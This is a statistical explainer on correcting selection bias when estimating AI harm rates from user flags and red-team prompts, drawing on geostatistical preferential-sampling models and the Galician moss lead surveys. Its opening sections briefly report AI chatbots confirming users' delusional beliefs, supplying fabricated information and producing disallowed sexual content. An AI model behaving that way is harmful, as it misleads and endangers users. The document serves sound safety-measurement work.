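# Estimating AI harm rates from outputs selected because they look harmful: preferential sampling corrections and their limits

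## What a harm rate is and how selection distorts it

An AI system's harm rate, p, is the share of a stated population of its outputs or conversations that is harmful under a stated definition. Developers need it to decide whether a model is fit to release and whether an update made it safer. But they often learn of harmful outputs only because someone thought the outputs looked wrong, and a collection built that way does not resemble the traffic it came from. Spatial statisticians call this preferential sampling, where the choice of measurement sites depends statistically on the values at those sites. For example, a city that puts its air monitors where residents complain of smoke will record dirtier air than the city's average. Statisticians correct for this by modeling the pollution and the choice of sites jointly. Whether a similar approach can work for AI outputs depends on how selection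 affects the harm rate.

Selected data on AI harm comes mainly from flags, red-team prompts and incident reports. A flag is a mark, such as a thumbs-down, by a user or an automated monitor that brings an output to a reviewer's attention. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) puts the share of interactions that receive any user feedback at only 0.5% to 5% in deployed systems.

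Red-team prompts are requests that human or automated testers write to make a model misbehave. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) distinguishes red-teaming, which laboratories use to catch harmful behaviour before release, from risk evaluation, which has to infer how the model will behave after release on queries nobody has seen yet.

Several databases collect incident reports, which are published accounts of AI harm or of events that could have led to it. An entry can start from a news article and involve no harm. For example, the OECD's *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026) records the launch of a model because of what the model might do.

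### Four choices behind every rate

A harm rate means little until its author specifies the population, the unit of counting, the definition of harm and the period. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) specifies all four. The population is consumer traffic on Claude.ai, the chatbot of the AI company Anthropic, the unit is the conversation, and the period is 12 to 19 December 2025. One of the paper's definitions, "severe reality distortion potential", covers conversations in which the AI confirms delusional beliefs or supplies fabricated information. Among 1.5 million randomly sampled conversations, the rate was 0.076%. A language model labelled the conversations after a cheaper model had screened out those it judged irrelevant. The screen kept almost 90% of the conversations that showed a moderate or severe sign of any of the problems under study, so by itself it lowers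 the measured rate slightly.

A harm rate depends on what counts as harm and on the unit being counted. When Sharma and colleagues counted only conversations with signs that the user had adopted the distorted belief, the rate was 0.048%. The unit can matter more than the definition. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that about 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, but only 0.01% of messages did. For heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, the figures were 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages. These are rates of distress among users, not of harmful outputs, but the choice of unit affects both in the same way. A user sends many messages, and one of them is enough to put the user in the count, so one company's per-user figure can't be directly compared with another's per-message figure.

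The population behind a harm rate is usually narrower than its name suggests. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and they excluded temporary chats, enterprise accounts, API traffic and conversations with attached files. They note that their rates best represent that slice of use. People with a reason to hide a conversation may well prefer temporary chats, so whether a conversation is in the population can depend on whether it is harmful.

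The period a rate covers needs the same care, because in the same data the rate of a given misbehaviour often varied more during one model's lifetime than it changed from that model to the next. Updates to the models' standing instructions made this comparison less clear, however.

### A million conversations and two wrong rates

Suppose a chatbot holds 1,000,000 conversations in a month and 1,000 of them are harmful under some fixed definition, so the harm rate is 0.1%. Users flag 20% of the harmful conversations and 0.5% of the harmless ones. Reviewers then read every flagged conversation and judge each correctly.

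| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 4,995 | 994,005 | 999,000 |
| Total | 5,195 | 994,805 | 1,000,000 |

The developer sees only the "Flagged" column and the grand total, which allow two simple estimates of the harm rate. Dividing the 200 confirmed cases by the 5,195 flags gives 3.9%, about 38 times the true rate. Dividing them by all 1,000,000 conversations gives 0.02%, one fifth of the true rate. The true rate lies between these estimates, but they differ by a factor of nearly 200, and the developer can't tell from the visible numbers where in that range it falls.

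Most of the flags are false alarms because harmful outputs are rare, even though users are far more likely to flag a harmful output than a harmless one. OpenAI compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

Gaps of this size occur in practice. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for that family of models, includes both kinds of rate. On "challenging" prompts, which OpenAI built around cases where existing models had answered badly, GPT-5.6 Sol produced disallowed sexual content 5.2% of the time. A forecast from uniformly sampled ChatGPT conversations put the same category at about 0.07% of the model's turns, about 74 times lower. OpenAI warns that the challenging-prompt scores do not represent average traffic, and gives the same warning about the difficult cases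 and jailbreak prompts in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

Williams and colleagues found that scores on selected prompts did not reliably rise and fall with the true rate, so dividing those scores by a constant would not have corrected them. They looked at categories of disallowed content whose real rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more from one model to the next. Challenging prompts predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Running a uniform sample of real conversations through the new model predicted it 92% of the time.

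### The odds rule

How far a flagged sample misleads has an exact form. Write H for "harmful" and F for "flagged". By Bayes' theorem,

P(H | F) = P(F | H) × p / P(F)

P(not H | F) = P(F | not H) × (1 − p) / P(F)

Divide the first line by the second. The overall flagging probability P(F) cancels, which leaves

P(H | F) / P(not H | F) = [P(F | H) / P(F | not H)] × [p / (1 − p)]

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The bracket in the middle is the flag ratio, κ, which is the probability that users flag a harmful conversation divided by the probability that they flag a harmless one. The odds of harm among flagged conversations equal the odds in the whole population multiplied by κ.

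In the example, κ is 20% / 0.5% = 40. The population odds of harm are 1,000 to 999,000, or 1 in 999. Multiplying these by 40 gives 40/999, about 0.04, which matches the odds among the flagged conversations, 200 harmful to 4,995 harmless. When harms are rare, odds and probabilities are nearly equal, so the harmful share of flagged conversations overstates the harm rate by a factor a little below κ.

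Reversing the rule corrects for selection, because dividing the odds of harm among flagged items by κ gives the population odds. But the result depends heavily on κ. From these same flags, a developer who believed κ was 10 would estimate a harm rate of 0.4%, while one who believed it was 100 would estimate 0.04%. A developer cannot determine which value is right from the flags alone.

The other wrong rate, confirmed cases over all conversations, equals p × P(F | H), so its error depends on the share of harmful conversations that users flag, not on κ. Either wrong rate can change over time even if the model's harm rate, p, stays the same. If a redesigned button doubles flagging of both harmful and harmless conversations, κ stays at 40 and the harmful share of flagged conversations stays at 3.9%, but confirmed cases per million conversations double from 200 to 400. If users instead stop flagging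 half of the harmless conversations they used to flag, confirmed cases per million stay at 200, but the harmful share of flagged conversations rises to 7.4%.

### Three kinds of selection

The odds rule treats all harmful conversations alike, but in practice selection also varies with topic, language, type of account and many other factors. The selection mechanism is the process that decides which outputs somebody examines, and it is described by each output's probability of being examined. Whether a correction is possible depends on which factors affect that probability.

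Selection is sometimes unrelated to harm. Suppose reviewers ignore the flags and draw 100,000 of the million conversations at random. They should find about 100 harmful ones, give or take 20, which gives a rate of about 0.1%. Here κ is 1 and the sample needs no correction. However, the reviewers read 1,000 conversations for each harmful one they find, compared with 26 when they review flagged conversations.

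Researchers at OpenAI drew roughly 100,000 random conversations from the public collection WildChat and had five of the company's models write new final answers for an automated grader to judge. In a sample that size, a single bad answer amounts to a rate of 0.001%, and a failure needs a true rate of about 0.003% to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once. A random sample also represents only the collection it is drawn from. Because WildChat is not ChatGPT's traffic, the researchers compared their results with production rates.

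In other cases, selection depends only on something the developer has recorded, such as topic. Suppose 200,000 of the million conversations concern users' personal lives and 800 of those are harmful, a rate of 0.4%. The other 800,000 include 200 harmful conversations, a rate of 0.025%. A safety team worried about personal conversations reviews a random 10% of them and a random 1% of the rest. It finds 80 harmful conversations among the 20,000 personal ones it reviews and 2 among the 8,000 others. Pooling the two samples gives 82 harmful conversations in 28,000, or 0.29%, nearly three times the true rate of 0.1%.

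The repair is to take the rate within each topic and weight it by the topic's share of all conversations:

p = 0.2 × 0.4% + 0.8 × 0.025% = 0.1%

This is reweighting by recorded features. It works because conversations were drawn at random within each topic, so κ is 1 within each topic, even though it is about 2.9 over the whole million. It requires a topic label for every conversation, reviewed or not, and some reviews in every topic. The estimate can also be imprecise, because each harmful conversation found outside the personal topic counts as 100. If the sample had happened to include four of them instead of two, the estimate would have been 0.12%.

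Harm rates in real traffic differ enough between topics for this to matter. Sharma and colleagues use "disempowerment" as an umbrella term for distorted beliefs, values and actions. They found moderate or severe potential for it in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in below 1% of those on software development, which made up around 40% of usage.

The hard case is selection that depends on harm even after the recorded features are known. Go back to the user flags, and suppose that users flag 20% of harmful and 0.5% of harmless conversations within each topic. The personal topic then yields 160 harmful conversations among 1,156 flags, or 13.8%. The rest yields 40 among 4,039, or 1.0%. Weighting those by the topics' true shares gives

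0.2 × 13.8% + 0.8 × 1.0% = 3.6%

The unweighted estimate was 3.9%, and the true rate is 0.1%. Reweighting corrects the proportions of the topics, but κ is still 40 within each topic. Finer topics would help only if they came close to separating harmful conversations from harmless ones, and a developer who could do that would not need flags.

Statisticians call this situation "missing not at random". The missing data here are the verdicts on conversations that nobody examined. The term belongs to a framework that goes back to a 1976 paper by Donald Rubin. *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* (Seaman, Galati and colleagues, 2013) quotes Rubin's definition and makes it precise. Data are "missing at random" if, given what was observed, the probability of the observed pattern of gaps is the same whatever the missing values are. Selection by topic alone meets that condition, but selection by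 user flags does not. A lottery meets a stricter condition, "missing completely at random", a phrase that does not appear in the 1976 paper.

Morandi and Viswanathan describe user feedback as missing not at random, and they measured how much error this can cause. They took answers from a public dataset, all scored by GPT-4, and counted the 62% with high scores as satisfactory. They then hid the scores and simulated users who rate only some answers. When the chance of a rating depended on topic alone, reweighting by topic came within 0.2 percentage points of the true share of satisfactory answers. When dissatisfied users were up to ten times as likely to respond as satisfied ones, the same reweighting missed by 24.6 points. The plain average of the ratings missed by 36.3 points, so reweighting removed about a third of the error.

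Their simulated users complain more when an answer is bad, but real users do not always do so. In Claude.ai's feedback data, Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential drew a higher share of thumbs-up than the average rated conversation. The pattern held in every domain, so weighting by domain would not remove it. When users like the harmful responses, κ can fall below 1. If κ were one half in the million-conversation example, harmful conversations would make up 0.05% of the flags, which is half the true harm rate.

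## The shared latent process model

Suppose a city has 100 air monitors, each giving a reading for one place, and wants to know the pollution level everywhere else and the average across the city. Statisticians describe this problem with three quantities. The city observes X, the list of monitor locations, and Y, the list of their readings. It can't observe S, the latent field, whose value at each place x is the true pollution there minus the average level.

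Sampling is preferential when S and X are statistically dependent. Diggle, Menezes and Su (2009), in *Geostatistical Inference Under Preferential Sampling*, write this as

[S, X] ≠ [S][X]

where square brackets mean "the distribution of". In other words, somebody who saw only the positions of the monitors, without a single reading, could already guess better than chance where the air is dirty. Most later work starts from the journal version of the paper, *Geostatistical inference under preferential sampling* (2010).

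### Uneven sampling and known causes

A city can place its monitors unevenly without sampling preferentially. Suppose its engineers put twice as many monitors per square kilometre in the north as in the south, because the maintenance depot is in the north, and choose the exact sites by lottery. If the depot's position is unrelated to pollution, the sites are independent of S, and standard methods for drawing pollution maps still work.

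Sampling may no longer be preferential once the model includes a known cause of the pollution. Suppose pollution and monitors both concentrate near main roads, and the analyst has a road map. The analyst can then add distance to the nearest road to the model as a covariate, a recorded feature that helps explain the readings. S becomes the part of the pollution that roads do not explain. The sampling is not preferential if, at any given distance from a road, places with monitors are neither cleaner nor dirtier than places without them. The same 100 monitors can therefore be a preferential sample for an analyst who lacks the road map but not for one who has it. Adjusting for distance in this way is the spatial version of reweighting by topic.

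Covariates often fail to remove the dependence. Vedensky, Parker and Holan (2023), in *A Look into the Problem of Preferential Sampling through the Lens*, describe a simulation by Gelfand, Sahu and Holland that added population density to a model of pollution. Population density was related to both pollution and the choice of sites, yet including it did little to reduce the bias. Conn, Thorson and Johnson reached a similar conclusion in a study of animal populations, because available covariates often explain only a small part of the variation.

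Suppose residents' complaints cluster where the air is dirty, but the city takes its readings on a fixed grid. The complaint locations depend on S, but an analyst who ignores them still gets valid estimates from the grid readings and loses only some information. Ignoring them becomes a problem when the city takes its readings at those locations.

### The three assumptions

Diggle, Menezes and Su built a model of preferential sampling on three assumptions. Ho and Stoyan had studied essentially the same model in 2008, but Diggle and colleagues worked out how to fit it to data and use it to make predictions.

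The field S is a stationary Gaussian process with mean 0 and variance σ². "Gaussian process" means the values of S at any set of places jointly follow a normal distribution. "Stationary" means the mean and variance are the same everywhere, and the correlation between the values at two places depends only on the distance u between them. The function ρ(u; φ) gives that correlation, which fades more slowly with distance when φ is larger.

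**The sites.** Given S, the monitor sites X form a Poisson process with intensity

λ(x) = exp(α + βS(x))

The intensity is the expected number of monitors per unit of area near x. In a Poisson process, the number of monitors in one area is independent of the number in any other area once S is known. The parameter α sets the general density of monitors, and β is the preference parameter. If β is 0, the intensity is the same everywhere. If β is 2, a rise of 0.5 in S multiplies the density of monitors by e, or about 2.7. If β is negative, monitors are denser in cleaner places.

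**The readings.** Given S and X, the reading at site xᵢ is

Yᵢ = μ + S(xᵢ) + Zᵢ

where μ is the average level of pollution and the Zᵢ are independent normal errors with mean 0 and variance τ². The errors cover instrument noise and variation over distances too short for the monitors to pick up.

Preferential sampling enters the model only through the assumption about how sites are chosen. Each monitor measures the air around it without bias, so any bias in the city's average comes from where the monitors are placed. The model is called a "shared latent process" model because S appears in both the intensity of the sites and the readings.

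### The likelihood

Together the assumptions give the joint distribution of everything in the model:

[S, X, Y] = [S][X | S][Y | S(X)]

Here S(X) means the values of the field at the monitor sites. You can simulate from the model by drawing a field, placing monitors according to it, and then adding noise to the field's values at those sites.

Fitting the model means finding the parameters that make the observed sites and readings most probable. Because nobody observes S, the likelihood is an average over all the fields that could have occurred:

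L(θ) = E_S { [X | S][Y | S(X)] }

where θ stands for μ, σ², φ, τ², α and β together. For each candidate field, one works out how probable it makes these monitor sites and these readings, and then averages the results. Bayes' theorem turns the average into a more revealing form:

L(θ) = [Y] × E_{S|Y} { [X | S] }

In this form, [Y] is the probability of the readings when the analyst treats the sites as fixed. A conventional analysis maximises only [Y]. The other factor is the probability of the monitor sites, averaged over fields that fit the readings. When β is 0, this average does not depend on μ, σ², φ or τ², so a conventional analysis can leave it out without losing information about those parameters. Otherwise, leaving it out discards the information about how the readings were collected.

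The correction therefore acts only through S. *Optimal Design in Geostatistics under Preferential Sampling* (2015) shows this in a Bayesian version of the model, which alternates between estimating the field and estimating the parameters. Given a candidate field, the formulas for updating μ, σ², φ and τ² are the same as they would be without preferential sampling.

### Empty places as evidence

The correction comes from the places where nobody put a monitor. For a Poisson process with n sites in a region A, the probability of the sites is proportional to

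[X | S] ∝ exp{ −∫_A λ(x) dx } × λ(x₁) × … × λ(xₙ)

The product runs over only the monitor sites, but the integral runs over the whole region. If β is positive, a candidate field with high pollution in an area without monitors makes the integral large and the observed sites improbable, so that field gets little weight in the average.

In this example, β and σ² are both 1, and pollution is the same throughout a neighbourhood. The neighbourhood would get two monitors on average if its pollution were at the city's average (S = 0), 5.4 at S = 1 and 0.74 at S = −1. The chance that it gets none is 0.4% at S = 1, 13.5% at S = 0 and 48% at S = −1, so it is about 110 times as likely to have no monitors if its air is clean (S = −1) as if its air is dirty (S = 1). The most probable value of S is 0 before anyone looks at the sites and about −0.85 after the analyst finds no monitors in the neighbourhood.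 If β were 0, the expected number would be two whatever the pollution, and the lack of monitors would give no information about the pollution.

The model brings down an average that is too high by lowering the estimated pollution in the unmonitored parts of the map, which a conventional analysis would fill in with values from the monitored parts.

The analyst must therefore know every place where a monitor could have stood. A lake without monitors is not evidence of clean air. Kim, Calhoun and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping urban heat from citizen-collected data*, had to deal with this when they mapped air temperature from about 10,000 home weather stations in North Carolina, which tend to stand in wealthier and cooler neighbourhoods. They left out areas of water, and they set the expected number of stations in each census area to

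population × exp(α₀ + α₁f)

where f is the latent temperature field and α₁ corresponds to β. An area with few stations is then evidence about temperature only if it has few stations for its population.

The empty places become even more concrete in the version by da Silva and Gamerman (2022), in *Exact Bayesian Inference for Geostatistical Models under Preferential Sampling*. They put a ceiling λ* on the intensity:

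λ(x) = λ* × Φ(βS(x)/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which always lies between 0 and 1. One can then picture candidate sites scattered evenly over the map at density λ*, each of which becomes a monitor site with probability Φ(βS(x)/σ). The others are discarded sites, and each of them multiplies the likelihood by Φ(−βS(x)/σ), which is large where S is low if β is positive. Nobody recorded the discarded sites, so the algorithm draws their number and positions at random along with the field. This removes the integral over the region, which other methods have to approximate, usually by dividing the map into a grid.

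### How far the readings are off

The model gives an exact answer for the size of the bias at the monitored places. At a place chosen without regard to pollution, the probability density of S at the value s is proportional to exp(−s²/2σ²). Monitors appear at a rate proportional to exp(βs). The density of S at a monitored place is therefore proportional to the product of the two, and completing the square in the exponent gives

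−s²/(2σ²) + βs = −(s − βσ²)²/(2σ²) + β²σ²/2

The final term does not contain s, so it only rescales the density. The rest is a normal density with variance σ², as before, but with mean βσ² instead of 0. The readings are therefore centred on μ + βσ², so if β is positive, their plain average overstates the city's pollution by βσ².

The bias depends on the variance of the field as well as the strength of the preference. If pollution hardly varies across the city, the sampled places will be only slightly dirtier than average, even when the preference for dirty places is strong.

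The odds rule for flagged conversations comes from the same calculation. If S could only be 0 (harmless) or 1 (harmful), weighting by exp(βs) would multiply the odds of harm by exp(β), which is the flag ratio κ. When S is a continuous field, the weighting shifts the mean instead.

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On Ignorability of Preferential Sampling in Geostatistics*, generalise the result by letting the intensity depend on a second Gaussian field, which is related to S but need not be a multiple of it. The bias is then the covariance between that field and S at the same place, which equals βσ² in the original model. They also show that when the analyst fits a regression on covariates by ordinary least squares, preferential sampling in a large enough region biases only the intercept. A city with badly placed monitors could still estimate how fast pollution falls with distance from a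 road, but it would get the general level wrong. A harm rate is also a general level, so preferential sampling biases it in this model.

A monitor's presence also gives information about the air around it. Coeurjolly, Møller and Waagepetersen (2015) proved in *Palm distributions for log Gaussian Cox processes* that, conditional on points at given locations, a field of this type is still Gaussian with the same covariances, and only its mean changes. In the notation used here, each monitor raises the expected value of S at distance u by βσ²ρ(u; φ). These increases add up, so under the model the air is expected to be especially dirty near a cluster of monitors.

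### Why the corrected field is not Gaussian

In their preprint, Diggle and colleagues state that the distribution of S given both X and Y is Gaussian when the parameters are known, whether or not the sampling is preferential. This does not follow from their factorisation. Taking logarithms gives

log [S | X, Y] = log [S] + log [Y | S(X)] + β ΣS(xᵢ) − ∫_A exp(α + βS(x)) dx + constant

A distribution is Gaussian only if its log-density is quadratic. Both log [S] and log [Y | S(X)] are quadratic in S, and the sum over the monitor sites is linear, so these terms alone would give a Gaussian distribution. But the integral contains an exponential of S and is not quadratic, so S given X and Y is Gaussian only if β is 0. In the version by da Silva and Gamerman, the corresponding distribution is a skew-normal, an asymmetric version of the normal.

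The theorem by Coeurjolly and colleagues does not contradict this. It describes the field given that there are monitors at the stated places, but leaves open whether there are others elsewhere. The integral comes from also knowing that there are no others.

Kriging, the standard way to fill in a pollution map, predicts the value at a place from a weighted combination of the readings, with weights that depend on the estimated correlations. It is the right calculation when S given the data is Gaussian in the standard way. Hsiao and Waller (2025), in *Inverse sampling intensity weighting for preferential sampling adjustment*, note that kriging is not optimal under preferential sampling, even if the analyst knows the true parameters. Correcting the estimates of μ and σ² and then kriging as usual is therefore only a partial correction, because this approach makes no direct use of the places without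 readings.

### The simulation

Diggle and colleagues tested how badly kriging fails when an analyst ignores preferential sampling. They simulated fields on a unit square, with μ = 4, σ² = 1.5, φ = 0.15 and no measurement noise, and sampled each field at 100 sites. They then used kriging to predict the field at a point near the centre and compared the prediction with the true value. They repeated this 500 times for each of three ways of choosing the sites.

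In the completely random design, every place was equally likely to become a site. In the preferential design, the sites followed the model with β = 2. The clustered design used one field to generate sites in the same way, but took the readings from a second, independent field. Its sites are therefore as clustered as the preferential ones but unrelated to the values measured there, which separates the effect of clustering from the effect of preference. The table gives approximate 95% confidence intervals.

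| Design | Bias of the prediction | Root mean square error |
|---|---|---|
| Completely random | −0.01 to 0.06 | 0.35 to 0.42 |
| Preferential | 0.95 to 1.15 | 1.39 to 1.62 |
| Clustered | −0.05 to 0.10 | 0.76 to 0.92 |

Clustering roughly doubled the typical error but caused no detectable bias. Preferential sampling caused a bias of about 1, on a field whose standard deviation is 1.22. This is well below the theoretical bias of βσ² = 3 for a typical reading, probably because kriging relies on nearby readings where it has them. Where there are none nearby, its prediction moves towards the general level of the readings, which is too high.

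In a second set of simulations, they used parameters they had estimated from a survey of lead pollution in Galicia, in northern Spain: σ² = 0.138, β = −2.198 and a noise variance of 0.059. The bias under preferential sampling was then only −0.13 to −0.09. They attribute the difference partly to weaker preference, measured by the product βσ, which they report as 3 for the first set and 0.815 for the second.

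Those two numbers are on different scales. In the first set, σ is the square root of 1.5, or 1.22, so βσ is 2.45, and the reported 3 is βσ². In the second set, σ is 0.37 and βσ is −0.82, which matches the reported figure apart from the sign and rounding, while βσ² is −0.30. Preference was three times as strong in the first set when measured by βσ, which expresses the bias in standard deviations of the field, and ten times as strong when measured by βσ², which expresses it in the units of the readings.

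Their conclusion that preference was much weaker in the second set still holds, and the corrected figures fit the results better. The kriging bias was about nine times as large in the first set as in the second, close to the ratio of the βσ² values. In both sets the bias was a little over a third of βσ², but this may be a coincidence, since there are only two sets and they also differ in other parameters.

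The simulations also seem to conflict with a later theorem. A variogram is half the average squared difference between the values at two places, as a function of the distance between them, and analysts use it to estimate σ² and φ. Diggle and colleagues found that preferential sampling biased the variogram severely because the sites covered a reduced range of values. But Lu and colleagues proved that the usual estimate approaches the true variogram even under preferential sampling. The derivation of βσ² suggests that this is because preference raises the expected values at two monitored places by the same amount, which cancels in the difference between them.

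The two results apply to different situations. The theorem concerns a region that keeps growing until it contains many separate peaks and valleys. Diggle and colleagues used a square of fixed size that held only a few, so most of the 100 sites could cluster near the highest peaks. An analyst whose region holds only a few peaks should not rely on the theorem.

### Variants and cheaper substitutes

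The original model assumes that every variation in pollution that the covariates do not explain also attracts or repels monitors. Pati, Reich and Dunson relaxed this in 2011 by adding a second field. Shirota and Gelfand (2022), in *Preferential Sampling for Bivariate Spatial Data*, set out their version as

log λ(x) = α + η(x)

Y(x) = μ(x) + γ log λ(x) + w(x) + noise

where η and w are independent Gaussian fields. The field η drives the choice of sites and affects the readings through γ, while w covers variation in the readings that has nothing to do with the choice of sites. Traffic fumes that residents smell could belong to η, for example, and an odourless gas to w. The preference parameter has moved from the intensity to the readings, so γ = 0 means no preference. If w is absent, the model is the original one in a different notation, with γ equal to 1/β.

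The extra field makes the model more realistic but harder to interpret. Shirota and Gelfand caution that w is so flexible that a model with the preference term may not predict better than an ordinary spatial model without it. Finding that γ differs from zero therefore does not establish that the correction improves the map. Both findings depend on whether the data are informative enough to estimate the strength of preference.

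Other variants exist mainly because the full model is slow to fit. Diggle and colleagues approximated the likelihood by averaging over randomly simulated fields, and each run took several hours on a laptop. Dinsdale and Salibian‐Barrera (2019) later showed in *Methods for preferential sampling in geostatistics* that estimates from such simulations may not approximate the intended likelihood, and that widely available numerical methods do better for preferential sampling of moderate complexity.

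Kim and colleagues split the model into two stages, first estimating the intensity from the positions of the weather stations alone and then using it in a separate model of temperature. This makes it easier to see how much the choice of sites contributes to the predictions than when one field has to explain both the positions and the temperatures. They also approximate the field using its values at a limited number of points. Together, these methods let them produce hourly temperature maps for a whole state within minutes.

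Inverse sampling intensity weighting is simpler still. Survey statisticians have long weighted each respondent by one divided by the probability of being selected, so that people who were unlikely to be selected count for more. Vedensky and colleagues point out that the intensity is the natural counterpart of that probability on a map. Survey designers know the selection probabilities, but the intensity usually has to be estimated. In Hsiao and Waller's version, the analyst estimates the density of monitors around each site, weights each reading by one divided by that density, and limits the most extreme weights. The analyst then fits an ordinary spatial model with those weights and uses kriging to fill in the map. A monitor in a sparse area therefore counts for more than one in a dense area, but an area without monitors gets no weight.

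Hsiao and Waller compared this weighting method with the shared model in simulations with 100 or 800 sites. They placed the sites using three rules, only one of which matched the shared model's assumptions, and ranked 16 methods by the accuracy of their maps. The shared model had a median rank of 2, and so did the better form of weighting when it used the true intensities. With estimated intensities, the best forms of weighting had a median rank of 5, compared with 11 for uncorrected kriging. Uncorrected kriging still beat the shared model in 27% of the simulations.

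Weighting with the true intensities produced some of the best maps but underestimated the mean, μ, by 26%, giving about 3 on average when the true value was 4. One likely reason the maps were still good is that kriging falls back on the estimated mean in empty areas. The field tends to be low there, so an underestimated mean partly makes up for ignoring that samples are scarce where values are low. The error in μ is the more relevant test for anyone who wants a single rate and not a map. The shared model overestimated μ by only 1.6%, compared with 10.6% for the uncorrected analysis.

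Lu and colleagues offer a faster method for correcting the average. Under preferential sampling with a positive β, monitors with close neighbours tend to have higher readings than isolated ones. The method uses that pattern to estimate the bias in the intercept and subtracts it, without assuming a particular formula linking the intensity to the field. They tested it on simulated data with a true intercept of 1. When the data followed the shared model, with a field whose correlation faded quickly, the uncorrected estimate averaged 1.39, the shared model's 0.96 and the faster method's 1.06. The faster method took about 1 second and the shared model about 12 minutes.

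They also tried data in which the sites depended on a separate field that was related to S but not proportional to it, which made the shared model wrong. The shortcut then estimated the variance of the field better than the shared model did, but not its average level. The uncorrected estimate of the intercept was again 1.39. The shortcut lowered it only to 1.21, while the shared model lowered it to 1.07.

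## How the correction performs on environmental data

In a simulation, the researcher knows the true field and can check whether a correction brought the estimate closer to it. With real pollution nobody knows the true field, so a corrected map may differ from an uncorrected one without being more accurate. The most informative studies therefore include some measurements from sites chosen without regard to pollution levels. Diggle and colleagues had such measurements for Galicia, although from a different year than the preferential sample.

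### Lead in Galician moss

Moss takes up metals mainly from the air, so the lead in a moss sample shows how much lead reaches that place. Researchers sampled moss across Galicia in October 1997 and July 2000. In 1997 they sampled 63 locations, more densely where they expected lead levels to change sharply over short distances. In 2000 they sampled 132 locations on a near-regular grid, with gaps only where they had collected a different species. Diggle and colleagues treated the 2000 survey as non-preferential and asked whether the 1997 survey was preferential.

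The samples averaged 4.72 micrograms of lead per gram of moss in 1997 and 2.15 in 2000. Either pollution had fallen or the 1997 samples had come disproportionately from polluted places. To find out, Diggle and colleagues fitted the shared model to the logarithms of the 1997 readings, once with β free and once with β fixed at 0. The likelihood ratio statistic, which is twice the difference between the two log-likelihoods, was 27.7. If β were 0, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time.

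A joint fit to both surveys, assuming preferential sampling only in 1997, gave an estimate for β of −2.198, with a standard error of 0.336. At that value, places with lead levels one standard deviation above average have less than half as many sampling sites per unit area as places with average levels.

The negative sign of β was surprising. The survey had oversampled the more industrialised northern half of the region, so the sampled places were expected to be dirtier than average. The sign also depended on letting the two years have different means, so that most of the difference between the surveys was estimated as a real fall in pollution. With a single mean, the model could have explained the high 1997 readings only by a preference for dirty places, and β would have been positive.

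Diggle and colleagues supported the negative sign with a comparison within the 1997 data. The mean log concentration was 1.38 in the 47 northern samples and 1.62 in the 16 southern ones, so the oversampled northern half was cleaner. The difference is about two standard errors if the readings are independent, but nearby readings resemble each other, so the evidence is weaker than that.

### What the second survey added

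Diggle and colleagues could reject β = 0 using the 1997 data alone, but they could not tell how precise their estimate of β was. That precision depends on how sharply the likelihood curves around its peak. When they fitted a quadratic surface to the simulated log-likelihoods for 1997, they could not distinguish its curvature in β from zero. The surface explained 72% of the variation, compared with 93% when they used both surveys.

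The grid survey helped because data from both years could be used to estimate three shared parameters: the variance of the field, the distance over which its correlation fades, and the noise variance. A test found no clear difference between the years in these parameters (p = 0.10). The 1997 survey included pairs of sites close together, which help in estimating the noise variance, while the grid had few such pairs but covered the region evenly. The grid survey could not show the average level in 1997, because the model let the average differ between years.

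The correction changed the map of predicted lead concentrations more than it changed the estimated average. Predictions for Galicia in 1997 ranged from 1.286 to 5.976 without the correction and from 1.310 to 7.654 with it. Changes at individual places ranged from a decrease of 0.715 to an increase of 3.693. Converting from logarithms back to concentrations amplified these differences, and the medians of the predictions differed less. The estimated mean log concentration was 1.515, slightly above the plain average of 1.44, which amounts to about 8% more lead at a typical place.

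Diggle and colleagues checked their model of the site locations by counting how many other sites lay within various distances of each 1997 site and comparing the counts with those the fitted model implied. The real sites were slightly more clustered than the model implied (p = 0.03). Something besides lead probably drew the samplers to certain areas, but a model with only one field allows for no source of such clustering except lead and chance.

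### Reanalyses of the same moss

Dinsdale and Salibian-Barrera used the Galicia data to illustrate their objection that the simulated likelihood may not approximate the intended one. da Silva and Contreras Montenegro (2021), in *MCEM and SAEM Algorithms for Geostatistical Models under Preferential Sampling*, trace the problem to how the fields were simulated. Diggle and colleagues drew them from the distribution that would apply if sampling were not preferential, then averaged the probability of the sites over them. The formula is exact for an infinite number of fields. But when preference is strong, few of the simulated fields are likely to resemble one that could have produced the actual sites, so a finite average can be badly wrong.

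da Silva and Contreras Montenegro refitted the model to each year separately, using three methods. The first was the original Monte Carlo method. The second was the Laplace approximation that Dinsdale and Salibian‐Barrera had proposed, which replaces the average over fields with a calculation around the most probable one. The third, MCEM, alternates between simulating fields that fit both the sites and the readings and re-estimating the parameters from them. The table shows their estimates, with standard errors in brackets. The last two columns follow from their estimates of σ² and μ for 1997.

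| Method | β, 1997 | β, 2000 grid | Implied bias βσ², 1997 | Typical lead level, 1997 (µg/g) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | −1.514 (0.346) | −0.481 (0.254) | −0.22 | 4.7 |
| Laplace | −3.896 (2.785) | −0.847 (0.308) | −0.23 | 5.0 |
| MCEM | −2.754 (0.371) | −0.269 (0.246) | −0.53 | 7.3 |

All three methods give a negative β for 1997, but their estimates differ in size. Part of this difference barely affects the implied bias in the readings, because the Laplace estimate of β is more than twice the Monte Carlo one but comes with a smaller variance for the field. The Laplace standard error is so large that β could be zero, which is consistent with the flat likelihood that Diggle and colleagues found for 1997 alone.

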